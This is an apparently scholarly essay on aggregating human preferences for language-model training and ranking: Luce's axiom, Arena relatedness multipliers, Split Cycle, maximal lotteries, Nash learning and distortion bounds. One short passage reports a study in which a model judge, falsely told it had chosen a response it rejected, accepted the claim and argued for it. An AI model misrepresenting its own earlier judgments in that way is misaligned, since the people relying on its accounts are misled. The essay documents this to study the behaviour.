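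People may not have a ranking to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, who found that people often construct preferences when asked for them. In one classic result, people choose A over B but give B a higher numerical rating. The paper gives three reasons why a rater might pick A in only some contexts. The rater may have a weak preference for A, in which case training on the votes can be defensible. The rater may have no view. Or the votes may follow something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first. More votes won't remove a bias towards the first answer if every rater sees the answers in the same order.

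Language-model judges can also defend choices they didn't make. In a pilot for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-V3 that it had preferred the response it had just rejected. It detected the switch in 99 of 100 cases, which was easy because its earlier choice was still in the conversation. In one case where its first preference had been weak, it accepted the false account and argued for the other response.

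### Training on choices from longer lists

Xu and colleagues argued that human preferences for text violate Luce's axiom because so many responses are nearly equivalent. Reward models based on the axiom can then reward the wrong responses when raters choose from more than two options.

In the central example, two responses give a balanced account and a third takes a stance. Of the raters, 60% want balance and don't mind which balanced response they get, while the other 40% want a stance. If the developer fits Luce's formula to the choices, the result depends on how many balanced responses each rater sees.

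| Responses shown | Balanced 1 | Balanced 2 | Stance | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each kind | 60% | not shown | 40% | Balanced leads by 0.41 |
| Two balanced, one stance | 30% | 30% | 40% | Stance leads by 0.29 |

Raters who prefer a balanced response split their votes between the two balanced options. The fitted scores reproduce the three choice shares exactly, so neither a better fit nor more data would reveal the problem. Training on those scores moves the model towards the behaviour that most raters reject.

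Xu and colleagues also prove a general version. Let the developer sample lists of $k$ responses from a model that writes a balanced response with probability $\zeta$. With three or more responses per list, the minority's kind of response gets the higher reward if the majority's share of raters is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

This is the average proportion of balanced responses in lists that contain both kinds. For pairs it is one-half, so the majority wins. For lists of four from a model that writes balanced responses 80% of the time, it is about 0.66, so a 60% majority loses. A starting model that favours what the majority wants therefore makes the failure more likely. The proof assumes that raters are indifferent between responses of the same kind and that the reward model gives those responses the same score.

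An experiment with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" produced the same reversal. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, and was instructed to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of tests. When each list contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The three informative answers split the 70% between them, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the short answer.

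Xu and colleagues report results for a single question, without human raters, and they accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual training on pairs. They suggest converting each choice from a longer list into several pairwise votes. In the three-response example, this doesn't help if the developer records only that the chosen response beat the others, because the stance then beats each balanced response by 40 votes to 30, which gives the same 0.29 lead. Asking raters to rank the whole list does help, because the 60% who want balance put both balanced responses above the stance.

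Training on pairs can also fail if the method tries to match the population's proportions instead of maximising reward. Xu and colleagues analyse one such method, inclusive learning, which treats the model's probability of giving a response as a measure of that response's appeal. Suppose raters prefer one idea to another by 60 to 40. If each idea can be worded in ten ways, the trained model expresses the first 60% of the time. If the second can instead be worded in a hundred ways, that falls to 13%. Longer answers can usually be reworded in more ways, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour them.

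### Votes between related models

Debreu's objection also applies to choices between two options. Two near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people compare them on the few details that differ, and a slight advantage can decide most of the votes. The same advantage matters less against a different kind of option, because people's tastes vary more about which kind they prefer.

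Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this prediction on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. The votes covered 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, the researchers used public names and documentation to label each pair as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, models from different generations of one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

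$$\operatorname{logit} P(i \succ j) = k_{ij}(s_i - s_j)$$

where $s_i$ is a model's score and the multiplier $k_{ij}$ depends only on the label. Unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

| Relation | Example | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
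| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same lab, different generation | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%.

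The main estimates leave out ties, which matters because voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions but 35% of votes between unrelated models. Counting every tie lowers the multiplier for versions to 1.21 but hardly changes the other two. The multipliers also stayed above 1 when the researchers changed the mix of prompts, gave every model a separate score each week, or dropped 13 models that were hard to classify. A smaller set of votes on newer models from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Taken together, these differ clearly from 1, though the interval for each is wide. In that set, similar wording predicted decisive votes so well that the family labels added little, but the labels did add information in the 2024 data.

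*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a different reason why one score per model might fail. Some differences are harder to notice than others, so a 50–50 vote may mean either that two answers are equally good or that raters missed what separates them, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone. Using 15,001 Arena votes, Xing found that inconsistencies around cycles of comparisons made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess was weaker when ties counted as half a win. Limited attention would presumably bring votes between near-copies closer to even, because near-copies are harder to tell apart, but Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite. Limited attention could still affect other comparisons, such as those between a correct answer and a fluent one with a hidden error.

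Correcting for relatedness barely changed the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.9999 between the corrected and original orders, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and a multiplier above 1 widens a gap without changing which model is ahead.

### What happens with three answers

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can test the chain rule but not Luce's axiom itself. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models chose the best answer from sets of two or three, making 138,400 judgements in all. For each pair of related models, they measured the odds that a judge would choose an outside model's answer over the answer from one of the pair, first when the third answer came from the other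 model in the pair and then when it came from an unrelated model of similar strength.

Under Luce's axiom, adding a third answer doesn't change the odds between the other two. With the relative present, the outsider's log-odds against the twin rose by 0.10 on average (interval 0.05 to 0.16), which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. The relative therefore took a larger share of the twin's votes than of the outsider's. If all the models were equally strong and the relative were a perfect duplicate of its twin, the odds would double, a log-odds shift of 0.69.

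Pooling different prompts may account for much of even this small shift. Suppose two relatives always beat an outsider on coding prompts and always lose to it on poetry. Adding the second relative halves the first one's votes but doesn't change the outsider's, even though every judge keeps the same standards. The pet example works the same way, with kinds of people instead of kinds of prompt. Comparing choices within the same prompt reduced the average shift to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, though two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12.

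The evidence from people is weaker. Bakshi and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Ratings of related models rose and fell together, but choices clearly shifted for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. So there is good evidence that one score per model misstates the odds between related models, but much weaker evidence that individuals change their judgement of two answers when they see a third.

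### Reusing votes after the options change

A vote between two responses shown alone remains valid for that pair when the developer adds or withdraws other options, because the rater never saw those options. A choice from a longer list is harder to reuse. If the developer withdraws one balanced response in the three-response example and reuses the old choices, Luce's formula predicts that the other balanced response will get 43% of votes against the stance. It would actually get 60%, because everyone who wanted the withdrawn response would switch to it.

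Predicting the result of a comparison that nobody has made is also risky, especially between a new model and its predecessor. When Bakshi and colleagues tested ordinary scores on votes they had not used for fitting, the scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. It is simplest to compare the two models directly. In simulations based on their fitted model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points. Using ordinary scores to predict the win rate from votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many of those votes the developer collected.

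Multiplying the old log-odds by 1.37 is less reliable. When the researchers estimated the multipliers on earlier votes and applied them unchanged to newer models, the predictions tended to overshoot. The test was also too imprecise to establish that the multipliers improved predicted win rates.

Reward models may have a similar problem, because developers often train them on pairs of responses from the same model. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs. The multiplier was 1.02 in the part of the data released for training, and they consider the result inconclusive.

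### Models that allow for context

The *nested logit* is the smallest extension of Luce's formula. It places similar options in groups, called nests, and gives each nest a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It then divides the score difference between two options in the same nest by $\lambda$, so the multipliers in the Arena study correspond to values of $1/\lambda$. When people choose from longer lists, a new option takes votes mostly from others in its nest. The version for Arena votes needed only six extra parameters, three of them for ties, but someone has to decide in advance which models to group together.

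A *correlated probit* model can learn the groups from data. It gives each option a random value that varies between people or occasions, and estimates which values tend to rise and fall together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise votes can't determine these correlations, however many the developer collects. In the pet example, all three pairs split 50–50 whether or not "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same people. Choices of the best of three options do determine the correlations. The number of possible triples grows roughly with the cube of the number of responses, and a hundred responses form 161,700, but the number the researchers' method needs grows roughly with the square.

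Both models assume that each person picks whatever they value most at the time, with values that don't depend on the list. They can therefore produce the similarity effect but can never raise an option's share by adding another. Allowing for that requires scores that depend on the whole list, as in the *universal logit*:

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{e^{u(x,S)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{u(y,S)}}$$

This formula can fit any pattern of choices, so without restrictions it can't predict choices from a list nobody has seen. Zhang and colleagues split $u(x,S)$ into a basic score for $x$, an effect from each other option, an effect from each pair of other options, and so on. With ten options, there are 10 basic scores and 90 effects of one option on another, but 5,120 terms in total if every combination of options can have an effect. Their neural network, DeepHalo, computes these effects from features of the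 options and lets the developer limit how many options can interact. It can then make predictions for new options, if options with similar features affect one another in similar ways.

Even a small model fitted to choices from pairs may not predict choices from longer lists well. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a nested logit to their judges' choices from pairs and used it to predict choices from sets of three. It did worse than Luce's formula for three of the four judges. A developer who plans to show people three answers at a time should therefore collect some choices from sets of three.

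## Aggregation rules that resist changes in the option set

Suppose the developer has reliable votes on every pair of options, and raters judge each pair the same way whatever else is available. Withdrawing C from the original three rules still switches the Borda winner from B to A. An aggregation rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner avoids this, because an option that beats every rival still beats those that remain after one is withdrawn. With the original hundred raters, such a rule chooses A before and after the withdrawal.

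The difficulty comes when there is no Condorcet winner. Define the *margin* of $x$ over $y$ as the share of raters who prefer $x$ minus the share who prefer $y$:

$$M(x,y) = P(x \succ y) - P(y \succ x)$$

In the majority cycle described earlier, A beats B by a margin of 0.34, B beats C by 0.36 and C beats A by 0.30. With these raters' preferences, any single-winner rule that follows the majority on pairs must violate contraction consistency. A developer can accept a weaker condition, choose at random, or score each option by something other than how it compares with the other available options.

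### Setting aside the weakest majority

Ranked Pairs sorts the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each in turn, rejecting any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts B over C and A over B, then rejects C over A. The resulting order is A, B, C.

Split Cycle, a rule devised by the philosophers Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, sets aside the smallest majority in each cycle. An option wins if no remaining majority prefers another option to it. Here the rule sets aside C's majority over A, so A wins again.

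Both rules violate contraction consistency. If the developer withdraws B, the cycle disappears and C beats A. While B was available, both rules set aside C's majority over A, partly because of B's majority over C.

Holliday and Pacuit proposed a weaker condition called *stability for winners*. If $x$ wins without $y$ on the list, and a majority prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ must still win when $y$ joins:

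$$x \in C(S \setminus \{y\}) \text{ and } P(x \succ y) > \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; x \in C(S)$$

A rule can violate this condition in two ways. A newcomer is a *spoiler* if it loses but causes the old winner to lose too. It is a *stealer* if it wins even though a majority prefers the old winner. Berker and colleagues observe that protection against spoilers and stealers neither implies clone independence nor follows from it, since the newcomer need not resemble any existing option.

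Stability for winners can hold in a cycle because, unlike contraction consistency, it applies only when the old winner beats the newcomer. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner of each pair loses to the third option, so the condition allows the winner to change when that option is added.

Split Cycle always meets the condition. Adding $y$ can create new cycles, which may cause the rule to set aside more majorities, but it can't bring back any that the rule had already set aside. So every majority the old options have against $x$ is still set aside, and $y$ has no majority against $x$ because it loses to $x$.

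The price is that Split Cycle sometimes names several winners. Suppose another hundred raters compare four rules.

| Majority | Votes |
|---|---|
| B over D | 56–44 |
| B over C | 55–45 |
| D over C | 54–46 |
| A over D | 53–47 |
| C over A | 52–48 |
| A over B | 51–49 |

Without D, the other rules form a cycle whose smallest majority is A over B, so B wins. Since B also beats D, stability requires B to win from the full list. Without B, the smallest majority in the remaining cycle is C over A, so A wins. Since A also beats B, stability requires A to win from the full list too. Split Cycle selects both, while Ranked Pairs selects only A, which makes D a spoiler for B. If these shares are accurate, more votes won't break the tie. Any tie-breaker that picks one winner violates stability for the other.

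Neither rule depends on how often each pair appears in the comparison pool, as long as the developer measures every margin accurately, which is difficult. With 100 independent votes on a pair, the standard error of each share is nearly five percentage points, so C's measured majority over A could be 68% instead of 65%. The smallest majority in the three-way cycle would then be A over B, and B would win. Both rules also choose only among measured options and can't score unseen text, so they suit written rules and checkpoints better than freely generated responses.

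### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise comparison. If $p(x)$ is the probability of choosing $x$, the condition is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every option } y$$

Maximal lotteries come from a game in which two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice. A randomly chosen rater votes between the two options, and the winner takes one point from the loser. A player who always names A will lose on average to one who names C, because most raters prefer C to A. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no opponent can beat it on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

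In the majority cycle, the lottery must break even against each option, which gives three equations.

- Against A: $0.30\,p(C) = 0.34\,p(B)$
- Against B: $0.34\,p(A) = 0.36\,p(C)$
- Against C: $0.36\,p(B) = 0.30\,p(A)$

The solution gives A a probability of 0.36, B 0.30 and C 0.34, each proportional to the margin between the other two options. If C is withdrawn, the lottery chooses A for certain, because A beats B.

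Contraction consistency holds if the whole lottery counts as the thing chosen, even though B's probability fell from 0.30 to zero when C was withdrawn. The original lottery included C, so it is no longer available. A maximal lottery that uses only the remaining options stays maximal, because fewer options could beat it. Similarly, a lottery that is maximal on each of two lists is maximal on the combined list, because no option on either list beats it on average.

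Brandl and Brandt (2020) showed that a method for comparing lotteries can also satisfy Arrow's independence. They assume that a person compares two lotteries by imagining one draw from each and asking which draw they are more likely to prefer. Under this assumption, comparing lotteries by their average margin is the only method that satisfies Arrow's independence, respects unanimity and treats everyone equally. The best lotteries under this method are the maximal ones. The result avoids Arrow's impossibility because the group's comparisons don't have to be transitive.

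The assumption about individuals is strong, because it requires someone who ranks the rules A, B, C to be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. A rater who finds B nearly as good as A, and C dangerous, would prefer B for certain.

Another argument for maximal lotteries is that they behave consistently when groups of raters are combined. A rule is *population-consistent* if any lottery it chooses for each of two separate groups is also one it chooses for the groups together. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in 2016 that, under some background assumptions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both this condition and composition consistency. Their proof described a population by the share of people with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters and weakens one of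 the assumptions.

Both conditions are necessary. For example, cubing every margin before solving the game preserves composition consistency but breaks population consistency, and it changes the probabilities in the cycle's lottery to about 0.41, 0.24 and 0.35. The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of possible options, which is reasonable when the options are pieces of text.

Randomness is essential to the result. Brandl and Brandt show that, under the same background assumptions, no rule that only names winners can be both population-consistent and clone-independent. Borda scoring is population-consistent but not clone-independent. Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle are clone-independent but not population-consistent, so under either rule A can win in each of two groups of raters and still lose when the developer pools their votes.

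### Exact and approximate copies

Composition consistency gives maximal lotteries full protection against exact clones. If the developer adds B′, a rewording of B that a majority likes less, the lottery in the cycle still gives A 0.36, B 0.30 and C 0.34, and gives B′ zero. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) has a related result for the lottery with the best worst case over a range of plausible margins. If a copy does no better than the original against any option, moving the copy's probability to the original never makes that worst case worse.

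Approximate copies are more troublesome. Halpern and colleagues report that adding one can change a maximal lottery, however close the copy is to the original. For example, suppose 501 of 1,000 raters prefer A to B, so the lottery chooses A with certainty. The developer then adds B′, an approximate copy of B. Two of the raters who prefer A to B rank the options B′, A, B. The other 998 rank B and B′ next to each other, half with B first and half with B′ first. B′ then beats both A and B by 501 to 499, so the lottery chooses B′ with certainty.

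The two raters do prefer B′ to A, so following the new majority is defensible. But such a small difference moves all of the probability. Kim and colleagues criticise this sensitivity in both Nash learning and ordinary reward learning.

### Nash learning and the reference model

Nash learning from human feedback applies the game to language models. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one raters would prefer, instead of giving each response its own score. The language model then trains against earlier versions of itself. For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for drift, the ideal result is a maximal lottery.

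In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The ideal result then satisfies

$$p^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}, \qquad R(y) = \sum_z p^{*}(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

where $\beta$ again sets how hard training pushes away from the reference. $R(y)$ is a Borda score, but the comparison pool is the trained model's own output. This equilibrium exists and is unique. For the majority cycle with an even reference, the results are as follows.

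| Options available | Maximal lottery | Penalised version, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.36, 0.30, 0.34 | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 |
| A, B | 1, 0 | 0.85, 0.15 |

The penalty softens the effect of withdrawing C and removes the abrupt flips at near-ties. With a 501–499 split between two options and $\beta = 10$, the penalised version gives the leader a probability of only about 50.2%. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) gives a general guarantee that the lottery changes at most in proportion to the change in the margins, with a tighter limit for a stronger penalty. The guarantee assumes a fixed list of options, so it does not cover adding or withdrawing one.

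Copies can matter again once there is a penalty, because each option starts with some probability under the reference model. Suppose the list contains only A and B, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 as above, and the developer adds an exact copy of B. A drops to 0.73 if all three start out equally likely, but stays at 0.85 if the two versions of B split B's original starting probability of one half. With a language model, then, an idea gains an advantage if it can be worded in many ways and the reference model gives those wordings more total probability.

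The equilibrium described by the formula may also be hard to reach. The repeated training examined earlier can oscillate when the reference is fixed and the pool is drawn entirely from the latest model. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, proves that simple repeated updating converges quickly for any preferences if $\beta$ is below 2. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and developers who want stronger optimisation, with a larger $\beta$, may need a different algorithm.

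Vojnović mainly studies a network of models that each train on their own raters' votes while observing one another. When the models also share their reference points, the outcome depends on what they train against. In one example, a central model with a quarter of the influence prefers response X to Y by six reward points, while two others, with the remaining three quarters, prefer Y to X by one point. With fixed rewards, X wins by 1.5 (0.25 × 6) to 0.75 (0.75 × 1). If the models instead train against one another's current output, only win probabilities above one half count. The central model then contributes at most 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5) to X, and the others contribute about 0.17 (0.75 × 0.23) to Y, so Y wins. When the opponents and references both change, the average policy over many rounds is approximately a maximal lottery of the weighted votes.

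### Should behaviour be random?

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects that the equilibrium must randomise when no option has majority support against the others, and that randomising can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. In the cycle, a user who receives C on one attempt may receive A on the next. Anyone who wants C can keep asking, and has an 87% chance of getting it at least once in five attempts, which would defeat the purpose of a rule about refusing dangerous requests.

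One defence of the lottery is that it at least breaks even against every option in the cycle, whereas any fixed choice loses to some alternative by about two to one. But the lottery breaks even only on average over draws. When it gives a user A, 65% of the population would still have preferred C. The defence is more persuasive for matters such as style or which arguments to mention first, where variety between conversations does little harm, than for rules that people need to rely on.

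A developer can draw one rule from the lottery and apply it to everyone until the next revision. This restores consistent behaviour across users but leaves an important policy to chance. Ma and colleagues instead treat every option with positive probability as a winner. In the cycle, all three rules win, so the developer has to choose among them on other grounds.

Maximal lotteries also do not give different opinions fair shares of the probability. With the original hundred raters, the maximal lottery always chooses A, although 40 raters prefer B. In the cycle, if five of the raters who rank A last moved it to first place and changed nothing else, A would still get 0.36, while C's probability would rise to 0.44. Kim and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries can even reduce an option's probability after raters move it up.

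Choosing a rater at random and adopting that person's favourite gives proportional shares. With the original raters, A gets 55%, B 35% and C 10%. If C is withdrawn, A rises to 60% and B to 40%, so no remaining option loses probability. However, this rule gives no probability to a compromise that everyone ranks second. Kim and colleagues show that pairwise totals aren't enough to implement the rule, because populations with different first choices can produce identical win probabilities.

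### Rating one option at a time

If raters give each option a number without comparing it with the others, the developer can rank options by their average rating. Like the median grades described earlier, these averages don't depend on which other options are listed. The method therefore satisfies contraction consistency and path independence, and adding a copy of an option with the same ratings doesn't change the order of the other options.

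All of this depends on the ratings staying the same when the list changes. Suppose the original hundred raters use a scale from −10 to +10, and each gives their favourite +10, their least favourite −10 and the middle rule 0. The average ratings are 1.5 for A, 3.0 for B and −4.5 for C, so B wins. If C is withdrawn and the raters use the full scale again for the two remaining rules, A averages +2 and B averages −2, so A now wins, the same reversal as under the Borda count.

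The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people's ratings are a compromise between two habits. They judge an item by where it lies between the best and worst they have seen, and they also tend to use each part of the scale about equally often. The first habit makes ratings sensitive to extreme options, and the second makes them sensitive to near-duplicates, since raters may give ten similar good answers more widely spread scores.

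Keeping old ratings avoids the reversal when the developer only withdraws options. A new option still needs ratings, and the people who rate it may have seen a different list from the one earlier raters saw. The developer can describe what each point on the scale means and include a few unchanged answers in every batch. If the average ratings of those answers change, either raters are using the scale differently or their opinions have changed.

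Stable ratings still don't guarantee a choice that most people support. If 60 raters give A a 6 and B a 5, while 40 give A a 0 and B a 9, B wins with an average of 6.6 to A's 3.6, although 60% prefer A. Someone who trusts the ratings will see this as a strength, since the 40 care much more. But averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate, and one person's points are hard to compare with another's.

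### A frozen reference pool

The developer can get a fixed scale without absolute ratings by comparing every candidate with the same unchanging set of reference responses. A candidate's score is its average win rate against this set. Adding or removing other candidates doesn't change the score, so the method satisfies contraction consistency. Copies of candidates don't distort the scores either, because they don't enter the reference set.

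But someone has to choose the pool, and that choice can decide the result. With the original hundred raters, if the pool is frozen as an even mix of A, B and C, B stays ahead of A even after the developer withdraws C as a possible rule. The method violates stability for winners for the same reason. If A is the only option and B is added, B wins even though a majority prefers A.

A frozen pool also becomes less useful as models improve, because new candidates beat nearly all the old responses and their scores bunch together near 100%. If two checkpoints beat the pool 97% and 98% of the time, each would need nearly 2,000 votes for the gap to reach two standard errors. If the Bradley–Terry formula held, the better checkpoint would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the other, and roughly 100 votes would be enough to put that win rate two standard errors above 50%. Old responses may also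 contain outdated facts or styles, so beating them becomes less informative about current users' preferences.

Replacing the pool restores sensitivity, but scores against the new pool are on a different scale. The developer can connect the two scales by scoring some of the same candidates against both pools, but can't assume that the candidates' order will stay the same. If the developer chooses the new pool before seeing how the current candidates perform, they at least can't pick it to favour one of them.

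### How much average welfare a rule can lose

A poorly chosen pool can do more harm than reversing a narrow preference. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best available policy's average utility to that of the policy a method learns. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the average utility of the best available policy.

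They assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula with those values multiplied by a number $\eta$. A larger $\eta$ makes votes follow the person's values more reliably. With $\eta = 5$, a person picks the response they value more 99% of the time when they value the two at 1 and 0, and 62% of the time when the values differ by 0.1.

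Some loss is unavoidable if each person supplies only one vote. Suppose 2.5% of people value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With $\eta = 5$, these proportions make every pairwise vote split almost exactly 50–50. The votes can't reveal that X is special, yet its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other response. No method can guarantee a distortion below the following value when there may be many responses:

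$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is about 2.5 for $\eta = 5$ and 5 for $\eta = 10$. Nash learning achieves this bound, given enough data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, restate the short proof. For values $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the expected margin of a vote satisfies

$$2\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - 1 \leq 2\eta\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta}$$

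The equilibrium policy has an average margin of at least zero against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest welfare. If $W$ is the average utility of the equilibrium policy and $W^{*}$ is that of the highest-welfare policy, then averaging the inequality over people and responses gives $0 \leq L W - \ell W^{*}$. So $W^{*}/W$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals the bound above.

Reward learning compares responses indirectly, through their results against the pool, and the proof has to apply the inequality twice. The methods differ much more when the trained model must stay close to a reference model.

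| Method | No limit on drift | Must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | At least about $\eta$, at most about $\eta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |

These approximations hold for large $\eta$. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, reward learning has no finite bound in the second case, even for a fixed $\eta$. Nash learning keeps its bound under any sampling method that gives every pair some chance of appearing, though it needs more data when some pairs are rare.

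Gölz and colleagues explain the failure with three responses. In a version with invented numbers and $\eta = 5$, 95% of people value X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 5% value only Y, at 1. Raters prefer X to Y 69% of the time, and X's average utility is 0.19 against 0.05 for Y. But if Z makes up 95% of the comparison pool, the rewards for X and Y depend mostly on how often each beats Z. Y beats Z 5.6% of the time, mostly because of the 5% who value it, while X beats Z only 4.2% of the time, so Y gets the higher reward.

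This matters when the reference model almost never produces Z, which has the highest reward of all, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that. The choice is then between X and Y, and reward learning favours Y. Nash learning uses the votes between X and Y directly and favours X. Gölz and colleagues note that many copies of Z in an evenly sampled pool would cause the same failure, so near-duplicates can greatly reduce welfare as well as change a ranking.

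The bounds describe the worst case, and most populations may lose far less. They also concern average welfare over everyone, so a policy can meet them while serving a particular group badly. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the model give different lotteries to different users. Their experiment used people's ratings of only four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method needs to know which groups each user belongs to.

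The analysis also shows how to reduce the number of votes that the guarantee requires. If the developer samples pairs uniformly, that number grows with the number of pairs. If each comparison includes one response drawn from the current policy, it grows only with the number of responses. For a thousand responses, the second method requires about 500 times fewer votes.

### The rules compared

The table's entries hold when the data are exact and each rule's choice is recalculated whenever the list of options changes. "For lotteries" means that the condition holds when the whole distribution counts as the option chosen. An exact copy is an option that raters treat just like the original.

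| Rule | Chooses a Condorcet winner | Contraction consistency | Stability for winners | Exact copies harmless to others | Population consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda scores | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | For lotteries | For lotteries | Yes | Yes |
| Average ratings, if raters do not rescale | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
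| Win rate against a frozen pool | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

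## Comparing model versions as others enter and leave

Most public rankings of language models fit Bradley–Terry scores to pairwise votes rather than using Split Cycle or maximal lotteries. These scores tend to follow Borda scores, so a model's rank can depend on which other models are included. A developer deciding whether to release a new checkpoint can face the same problem, often with far fewer votes.

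### Head-to-head votes, shared scores and live tests

The most direct way to compare a new checkpoint with the one in service is to show raters an answer from each and count the votes. Adding or removing a third model does not change that count. But when there are many models, each pair may get few direct votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chatbot Arena, now known as Arena, has about 300 models and more than 5 million votes on text answers. Three hundred models form 44,850 pairs, so the average pair has little more than 100 votes.

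Bradley–Terry scores make better use of scattered votes. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, both results raise A's score relative to B's, even if nobody has compared A with B. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a typical model on Arena has thousands or tens of thousands of votes in total, across all its opponents. The drawback is that the order of A and B depends partly on how each did against C. Small shifts can matter because the models are so close. When the paper was written, the top model beat the 20th-ranked model only 58% of the time.

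In a live test, the developer gives different versions to different users and compares thumbs-up rates or usage. If nobody sees two versions side by side, a version's figures don't depend on which others are in the test, so they behave like ratings. Live tests also need large samples. If 80% of ratings for the old version are positive and 81% for the new one, the developer needs about 12,600 ratings of each before the difference reaches two standard errors.

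Developers say little about how they use these methods. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o is unusually open, but the company did not publish the win rates, the size of the A/B test or the number of other checkpoints it had considered. Its release notes describe what changed in an update but not how the company chose it. Arena tells its users that AI companies privately try many variations before each release. Outsiders therefore usually see the chosen version but not the alternatives it was compared with.

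### When a competitor joins or leaves

A model's rank can depend on which other models are listed, even without human raters. Zhang and Hardt (2024), cited by Fleisig and colleagues, treated a benchmark made up of many tasks as an election, with each task as a voter. They showed that adding irrelevant models can reorder the others if the benchmark combines rankings. Suppose model B beats model A on most tasks. Under average win rates, A can still overtake B when a new model is added, if A beats the new model much more often than B does. Averaging test scores avoids this, because each model's average depends only on its own answers, but someone then has to decide how many points on a coding test are worth one point on a history test.

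Fleisig and colleagues measured the effect in more than 100,000 human votes on 55 Arena models. They added up to ten copies of one model, assumed that each copy would have the same results as the original, and recalculated the scores. For each model, they looked for the copies that helped it most. Its rank usually rose by between one and seven places, with an average of 2.7 and a maximum of 15, from 19th to 4th. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals tended to rise furthest, since a small change in score moved them past several others.

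These are the best cases a search found for each model, so they don't show how far ranks move when developers add models for ordinary reasons. Some of the movement may also come from chance. The data averages about 67 votes per pair, so each win rate has a standard error of about six percentage points, and ten copies of a model repeat the same chance errors ten times.

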